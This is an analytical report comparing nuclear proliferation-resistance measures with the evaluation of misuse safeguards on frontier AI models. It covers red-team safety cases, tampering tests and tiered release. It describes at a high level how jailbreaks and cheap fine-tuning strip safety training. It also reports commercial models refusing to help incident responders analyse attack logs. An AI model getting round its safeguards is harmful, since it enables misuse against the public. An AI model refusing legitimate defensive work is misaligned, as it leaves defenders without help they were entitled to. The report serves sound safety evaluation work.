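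The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* proposes five principles that form a step-by-step plan. Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at the institute, follow it in their example. The developer first specifies what the protections must achieve, including which attacker and kind of harm they must guard against, and then describes the protections. The next two steps are testing before release and testing while the model is in use, which is needed because many more people will look for weaknesses once the model is public. Finally, the developer explains why the evidence is good enough.

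That final argument is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the example, the developer wants to show that its AI assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. The assumed attackers are novices with less than $30,000 each, who must spend at least two weeks on an attempt to have any chance of success.

#### Measuring the effort

Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a novice would need. Red team members then try to get answers from the protected assistant. The developer compares each answer with what the unprotected model would have said and scores the answer from 0 for no help to 1 for the same help. For each tester, the developer then plots a curve relating the time spent to the number of requests fulfilled.

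When the system would have banned a tester, the developer tells the tester and adds a time penalty. Actually banning testers during the experiment would waste their time and make the results erratic. A second red team determines the size of the penalty by testing how long it takes to get a new account despite the identity checks. Some ways of getting one are illegal, so experts have to estimate how long those would take.

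#### Converting effort into risk

The developer then estimates the annual harm in three situations: no assistant, an unprotected assistant and a protected one. In simplified form:

Risk = attempts per year × average chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success depends on how long a person keeps trying, so the average has to reflect how soon different people give up. Protections enter the calculation as lost time. If *r* is a number of requests, *Q* is the number a person would make per day without obstruction, and *E(r)* is the time needed to get *r* requests past the protections, then:

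P(success with protections after *r/Q* + *E(r)* days) = P(success without protections after *r/Q* days)

For example, a novice who makes ten requests a day needs 30 days to make 300 requests. If getting those requests past the protections takes another 90 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 120 as they would have had on day 30 with an unprotected model.

As an invented example, suppose there are ten attempts a year, and half of the novices give up after 30 days and the other half after 120.

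| | Chance of success after 30 days | Chance after 120 days | Average chance | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| Unprotected assistant | 2% | 6% | 4% | 0.40 |
| Protected assistant | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0.10 |

The unprotected assistant adds 0.35 successful attacks a year and the protected one adds 0.05. The developer multiplies 0.05 by the damage from each attack and compares the result with its limit.

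The answer also depends on how long the novices are willing to keep trying. If all of them were willing to spend 120 days, the protected assistant would add 0.10 successes a year, double the earlier estimate, with the same protections. Red teams cannot measure this willingness, so experts have to estimate it, along with the number of attempts and the damage.

#### Keeping the estimate valid

An estimate made before release can become wrong overnight if somebody discovers and shares a universal jailbreak. The hypothetical developer therefore has a red team test the model for as long as it is available, and promises to correct any dangerous weakness within a month. In the worst case, it would restrict access.

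To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the protections. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices who had just gained full access still had much work left to do. The one-month promise would be useless against an attack that someone could complete in a few days or with a handful of requests. Clymer and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

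#### How far the argument goes

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the risk estimate, which makes it easier to criticise than a statement that the protections are "robust". They say that some of the assumptions are false, though a developer could make all of them cautious. One assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Another is that the number of attempts each year is fixed, so the estimate leaves out people who try only because the assistant exists.

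Many of the supporting claims, including the claim that the test requests are representative, rest on expert assessment, so the National Research Council's criticisms of expert judgment in nuclear assessments apply here too. Clymer and colleagues call their risk calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They still think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, but warn that overly cautious estimates could raise false alarms and burden companies for no reason.

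The argument also depends on the protections staying in place. Part of the evidence offered for this is that nobody outside the company seems both motivated and able to remove them. That may be reasonable for a novice with $30,000, but a hostile state might well want to steal the weights of a leading model. A developer would need a separate argument about theft, and it has no equivalent of the red team's curves to support one.

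### Tiered release

A developer can widen access to a model in stages without publishing its weights. It can start with a few trusted users, then offer a filtered service to everyone, and relax the filters as evidence accumulates. Anthropic did roughly this in 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group in April, opened Fable 5 to the public in June with very broad filters, and narrowed those filters in August and September.

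A provider can reverse each of these steps, unlike the publication of weights. On 12 June, soon after the launch, Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the US government had issued an export control directive. The models later returned to service. The suspension cut off every legitimate customer, which is a serious drawback.

*Beyond the Binary* extends the idea to open-weight models. It proposes that developers open a model only in proportion to the safety they can demonstrate, and restrict access where there is a credible threat of misuse. Less capable models could then be published freely, while more capable ones would first need stronger evidence of safety. Government AI safety institutes would develop the risk thresholds and document how to test for them. The paper cites the UK institute's work on safety cases as an example of how a developer could present its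 evidence.

Clymer and colleagues' argument depends on bans, rapid repairs and the option of restricting access, so a published model would need different evidence. The developer would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous capability, that its built-in protections survive tampering, or that society can cope with the misuse that follows.

Tiers also work poorly if only some developers use them. In mid-2025, developers had no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that year as a hosted model, warning that it might increase the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, updated the same month Opus 4 was released, scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous. But one company's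 restrictions do less to prevent misuse when freely available models are nearly as capable.

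## Whether the nuclear measures fit AI evidence

The six Generation IV measures describe what a state would face on a particular pathway. AI researchers have published figures that resemble several of these measures, although they collected the figures for other purposes.

Nobody seems to have published a full application of the nuclear method to an AI model. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history, strategy or regulation to draw lessons for AI. They mostly concern arms races, treaties, international agencies and domestic safety rules. As Hatz describes them, none estimates the nuclear pathway measures for a particular model. The AI figures closest to those measures come from separate studies of different models and attackers, so together they don't provide an assessment of any one system.

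| Nuclear measure | Nearest published AI quantity | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | Results of tampering tests; failure rates of novices in a laboratory | The chance that a specified attacker fails over a whole pathway |
| Cost | Price of computing and training data | The attacker's budget; labour and equipment |
| Time | Training steps; hours of red-team work | Time for the rest of the pathway |
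| Fissile material type | Dangerous capability left after protections fail | An agreed ranking, and a level known to be harmless |
| Detection probability | Blocked accounts; filter interventions | The share of misuse that providers catch |
| Detection resource efficiency | None | Reviewers' time compared with legitimate use |

### Technical difficulty

The technical difficulty of a nuclear pathway is the probability that a given state fails for technical reasons. Tampering tests are the obvious counterpart for AI models. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues averaged each model's harmfulness over all the deliberate attacks, and they suggest that this average reflects how long an attacker might have to search for an attack that works. The average does resemble technical difficulty, because a model that fails under nearly every attack is easier to break than one that fails under a single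 unusual attack.

But the average is a score for the model's answers, not a probability of failure. An average of 0.8 could come from five attacks that each score 0.8, or from four that score 1 and one that scores 0. An attacker who picked one of the five at random would fail completely a fifth of the time in the second case and never in the first.

The nuclear estimate also applies to a particular state, with its own engineers and industry, while a tampering result depends on the skill of the researchers who ran the test, and they usually know the field well. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that AI developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker implicit or inconsistent. It proposes specifying six attributes of the attacker before an evaluation begins: technical sophistication,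 knowledge of the dangerous field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Specifying these would give AI evaluations something like the Generation IV threat definition, but it wouldn't show how often attackers with a given profile fail.

The failure rates in the 2025 laboratory trial with novices are the figures closest in form to the nuclear metric, because they apply to a described kind of person with a fixed amount of time. But they cover only the practical work. The removal of AI safeguards is measured separately, in tampering tests, and no study seems to have followed the same people through both.

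### Cost

The Generation IV International Forum scales cost to a state's military budget. AI researchers can often look up a price instead. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20 on OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports UK AI Security Institute estimates for the cost of one long run on a simulated network built for practising cyber attacks. The run would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

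These prices cover only the use of the model, not staff, computers or access to a real target, and a cheap run may not succeed. Commey adds that the institute used the developers' advertised prices but did not run the open-weight models through those developers' services, so its actual costs may have differed.

Tampering studies rarely compare the price of an attack with what the attacker could afford. The comparison hardly matters for the cheapest attacks, since a student and a state can both afford $200 for fine-tuning. It matters more for attacks that need specialised data, which may cost more than most individuals could pay but would be a small expense for a government.

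### Time

Tampering researchers mostly report training steps, which can be converted to hours only if the hardware is specified. Reported times can be very short. Gomes cites the UK institute's finding that a few dozen examples can remove some AI safeguards within minutes. For hosted models, the closest measure is how many hours a red team needs to get past the filters.

Each of these times covers a single segment, whereas the nuclear estimate covers the whole pathway. The difference matters because of the Forum's rule about parallel work. Suppose someone needs six months to set up a laboratory and a weekend to defeat a model's protections. The total is still six months, because the person can defeat the protections while waiting for equipment. Even a safeguard that took a month to defeat would not lengthen the project. It could make more difference to a cyber attack that needed little other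 preparation.

A delay also gives a provider time to spot a suspicious customer and close the account, but no provider monitors someone running a downloaded copy of the model.

### Fissile material type

The closest AI equivalent is the dangerous capability that remains once someone has defeated a model's protections. The comparison works well in one respect, because both describe what the adversary ends up with. OpenAI's worst-case assessment of gpt-oss-120b is the clearest example. According to Zhang, the model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting.

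However, fissile materials differ in measurable physical properties, such as the amount needed for a chain reaction. A model's capability depends on the questions it is asked, the tools connected to it and the user's skill. Tests of harmful behaviour also agree only partly with one another. In TamperBench, increases in the main harmfulness score correlated with increases in three other safety tests at between 0.54 and 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so a different test could have ranked the same models differently.

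The nuclear ranking also includes material that is nearly harmless. The Generation IV International Forum considers it essentially impossible to make a workable explosive from low-enriched uranium without enriching it further. AI developers have no equivalent. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. The tests are weakest at establishing that a model is nearly harmless, which is the evidence a developer most needs when deciding whether to publish its weights.

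### The two detection measures

The AI counterpart of detection probability would be the chance that a provider's monitoring detects attempted misuse before it succeeds. Inspectors and providers both have to distinguish violations from innocent anomalies, and both can respond in stages. The IAEA inspects more often as anomalies accumulate, and a provider can move from a warning to a ban.

No provider seems to have published an estimate of this probability, and none can count the misuse it fails to notice. Tests could help estimate it, since a developer knows how many attempts its own red team has made. However, the results Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5 cover whether testers got past the filters, not whether anyone noticed the attempts.

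Nuclear detection estimates are also uncertain. The Forum describes them as subjective probabilities that reflect the analyst's degree of belief. But nuclear inspectors have physical evidence. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that they can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and find traces of fissile material, and argues that no equivalent evidence exists for AI capabilities.

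No provider monitors a downloaded model, but others, such as a laboratory supplier, a cloud computing company or the police, might still notice an attempt to misuse it. Nuclear analysts face a similar problem with hidden plants, which governments and inspectors may find through satellite images, environmental samples or export records. The IAEA has no numerical detection goals for such plants, and nobody seems to have estimated the AI equivalent.

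The Forum observes that difficulty, cost and time may be weak barriers on some pathways, in which case detection matters most. For example, a state that could easily divert fuel from its own reactor may hold back because inspectors would notice. An open-weight model can have both weak barriers and weak detection, since its protections may be easy to remove and no provider can see who removes them.

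Detection resource efficiency has no published AI counterpart. It compares the energy a plant produces with inspectors' time, so an AI version would need to compare legitimate use of a model with the time staff spend reviewing conversations. That version would probably share one of the nuclear metric's faults, because a provider with millions of harmless users would look efficient simply because the metric divides the same review time by more conversations.

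### One success may serve everyone

A state that has diverted enough plutonium for one bomb must divert more to make a second, and nobody else gets the material unless the state hands it over. Model weights are different because copying them costs almost nothing. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) notes that a thief who steals weights could sometimes gain full use of a model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. Hatz cites a study of computing hardware by Sastry and colleagues, who compared chips with uranium but found no direct nuclear parallel to the release of trained weights.

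This changes the meaning of technical difficulty. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of defeating a model's protections, then:

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 300 people each have a 1 per cent chance of defeating a model's protection, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 95 per cent. If that person publishes the altered model, the others can use it without defeating the protection themselves. An assessor who reported a 99 per cent failure rate would describe the typical attacker correctly but greatly overestimate how long the protection would last.

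The calculation exaggerates the problem if everyone fails for the same reason, or if the person who succeeds keeps the result secret, as a criminal group might. It also applies only to what someone can copy. An altered model gives everyone the same answers but not the hands-on skill to use them in a laboratory. Copying is probably a bigger problem for cyber attacks, where the rest of the pathway may also be mostly software.

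Copying also undermines material accounting. Inspectors have a chance of detecting a theft of plutonium because less of it is left in the store, but copying a model leaves the original in place. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes letting licensed organisations hold the weights of a jointly trained model and monitoring them for copying and dangerous fine-tuning, by analogy with nuclear plants. The monitors would have to catch copying as it happened, since a later inventory would show nothing missing.

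However, someone who has a model's weights may still be unable to run it. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, it recommended running the model on at least 64 specialised processors, so someone with a home computer could not have used it. This barrier tends to weaken with time. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

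### What other models offer

The Generation IV goal is for a nuclear energy system to be "a very unattractive and the least desirable route" to weapons material. This standard is partly relative. All civilian reactors could meet it at the same time if each were less attractive than a dedicated military programme.

AI developers cannot all meet the equivalent goal in the same way, because an attacker's alternatives include other AI models. If ten companies each try to avoid being the easiest to misuse, one of them will still be the easiest, unless something else, such as a textbook or a hired expert, is easier to use. A company's relative position can also improve because a competitor releases a less protected model, which makes no one safer.

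Commey has worked out some of the mathematics of substitution. Suppose a developer could either release a model now or withhold it, and that people who are denied it look for an adequate substitute. In the simplest version, the capability that release adds for a member of some group, measured at time *t*, is:

Added capability = q × e^(−λt)

Here *q* is how useful the model is to that group and λ is the rate at which its members find substitutes. The second factor is the probability that a member still has no substitute by then. Commey's example sets λ at 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, who can steal weights or buy access through intermediaries, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, 39 per cent of the adversaries and 50 per cent of the defenders would still have no substitute. If the model is equally useful to both groups, immediate release adds more for the defenders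 than for the adversaries.

It adds most for people with almost no other route, whose λ is close to zero. Some of these people are opportunistic attackers, so the result does not support release in general. The rates are also illustrative rather than measured. Commey lists six unmeasured quantities, including the time that sophisticated attackers and defenders need to find a substitute and the number of attackers who would act only if a model were public.

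In July 2026 the UK institute found that leading open-weight models performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Commey warns against treating this gap as the time an attacker needs, because the attacker must also obtain and run the model. Still, an assessment of how much one hosted model adds to the existing danger may be out of date within a year because alternatives have appeared, even if the model and its protections haven't changed.

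### Attackers who learn

Technical difficulty falls as a state's engineers learn, but slowly enough for nuclear analysts to revise their estimates as the design develops. AI attackers can learn from published papers and shared software, and may be able to ask a newer model for help.

Defences change quickly too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) observes that best practice for AI safeguards can change each year, and that most government agencies lack the expertise to keep up. The protections in downloaded weights stay as they were at release while attacks improve. They are harder to update than the safeguards at an old reactor, where inspectors can add a camera.

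### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Most published argument about AI and nuclear technology concerns institutions, especially proposals for an "IAEA for AI". Some of the objections are also relevant to the nuclear measures.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison on three grounds: AI is useful for almost everything, it does not depend on any input that governments can keep from others, and its strategic value increases gradually, whereas a state either has nuclear weapons or does not. The article recommends relying on existing regulators and standards bodies, such as those for medicines and aviation, and warns that work on nuclear-style institutions takes time away from more practical measures.

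The point about inputs is the most damaging to a nuclear-style control regime. The article describes that regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something other countries cannot get elsewhere. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers already move them, and Chinese companies may learn to make them. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, are more confident about controlling AI through chips, because the United States and China hold more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power. They accept that very little can stop a model from spreading after its developer has released it openly. These limits are a serious problem for anyone drafting a treaty, but less of one for pathway analysis, since an analyst can record that a barrier is absent.

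Klyman and Piliero argue that no particular "mode" separates peaceful AI from harmful AI, because a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They see a harder line in nuclear technology, where they say reprocessing has no peaceful purpose. That overstates the difference, since civilian operators do reprocess spent fuel. But inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, while an AI provider often can't tell why somebody is asking about a virus.

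The objection about gradual value affects some kinds of misuse more than others. A working biological weapon would be as clear an endpoint for an assessment as a first nuclear weapon. Fraud and hacking have no obvious endpoint, since a slightly better model may just lead to slightly more of both. That makes the time or difficulty of completing a pathway hard to estimate, which may be why the Bayesian study of cyber misuse estimated annual losses instead.

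Hatz replies that critics of the analogy expect too much similarity. The works under review also draw on nuclear history for concepts to describe strategic competition, warnings about failed policies, and precedents for ambitious proposals. A nuclear policy can be instructive even if it clearly would not work for AI. Some of the writers are more hopeful about applying nuclear measures directly to AI. According to Hatz, Baker's study of arms control concluded that governments might be able to verify AI agreements if they concentrated on chips and developed verification methods early. Irma Arguello, who draws on non-proliferation for her own framework, calls weights the "fissile core" of AI and wants developers to protect them accordingly.

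Hatz's defence is persuasive about history and strategy, but it sets a low standard, since almost no comparison could fail if similarities and differences both count as useful. A stricter test is whether the pathway measures reveal gaps that AI researchers might otherwise overlook. The detection measures do this fairly well, because researchers have run thousands of tampering tests but hardly any evidence exists on how often a provider catches misuse. Arguello's metaphor does less well, because control of fissile material matters partly due to its scarcity, and published weights are not scarce.

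### Whether restricting access moves the risk elsewhere

Gomes argues that restricting access to open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative may displace risk rather than reduce it, because people who lose access turn to informal channels, smuggled hardware or foreign providers, and nobody can audit what they do. Gomes would prefer to make openness safer through checks built into AI chips and an international body with a role like the IAEA's.

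In 2025 the US Department of Justice broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69 per cent had evidence or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than two million of them by 2025.

These facts show that people get around restrictions, but they are weak evidence that the total risk stays the same. An office worker who uses a forbidden chatbot is not trying to build a weapon. The smuggling figure covers only the processors that got through, so it leaves out buyers who gave up. To test the claim, researchers would need to know how many would-be attackers move to another model after losing access to the first, and how much the new model helps them.

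Commey's model makes the claim more precise. Restriction gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage over defenders if the adversaries find substitutes faster. Withholding an AI model may still be the better policy if it keeps out many opportunists, or if the harm from a release would be permanent.

Restrictions on AI models can slow defenders. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. The response team wanted AI models to help it analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This is a single case, and Commey notes that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how long it takes to get an exception.

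Nuclear analysts can account for displacement, where a blocked actor turns to another route, because their pathways can include segments outside the system being assessed. AI tests usually cover a single model. If an assessor found that a provider's new identity checks had stopped most suspicious users, they would have to look at other models to learn whether those users had given up or switched to another model.

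### Criticisms that become weaker or stronger for AI

The National Research Council's complaint about expert judgment applies less strongly where researchers can run the attack themselves. Nuclear assessors can't measure resistance by having many states try to divert plutonium. With AI models, a second team can download TamperBench, run the same attacks with a single script and compare the results. Outside teams have already corrected some developers' claims about tamper resistance by repeating the developers' tests, whereas an overoptimistic nuclear estimate could go unchallenged for decades.

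AI researchers can also easily check how far a result depends on their assumptions. The Council found that nuclear analysts rarely did this. When Hossain and colleagues let the tampered models lose up to 20 per cent of their usefulness instead of 10, they found more harmful versions of the models, with especially large increases for two of the smaller ones. The apparent resistance of those two therefore depended partly on how much damage an attacker would accept.

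AI evidence can still be falsely precise. An AI judge can score harmfulness to two decimal places, and another team can reproduce the scores, but both sets of scores will reflect any bias in the judge.

Analysts in both fields can miss pathways, but this matters little when nearly all the attacks they test succeed. In TamperBench, one type of attack was the most harmful for 14 of the 21 models and had an average score of 0.84. Without it, the researchers would have drawn the same conclusion from ordinary fine-tuning, which averaged 0.82. Missing an attack would matter far more for a model that had resisted all the others, because the missing one might be the only one that succeeds.

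Red teams can change their approach when they meet a new defence, so an AI test can include some of the adaptation that nuclear analysts have to imagine. But the criticism that assessments go out of date is stronger for AI, where months can matter as much as years do for a reactor. Acton objects that many barriers last only as long as the host state chooses to keep them, and this objection is also stronger for AI, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals.

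Assessors can repeat tests with little effort mainly on the parts of a pathway that take place on a computer. The laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks and still produced too few successes for a firm comparison. To estimate the number of attackers and how long they would persist, AI assessors depend on expert opinion as much as nuclear analysts do, and the Council's advice on questioning experts applies to them unchanged.
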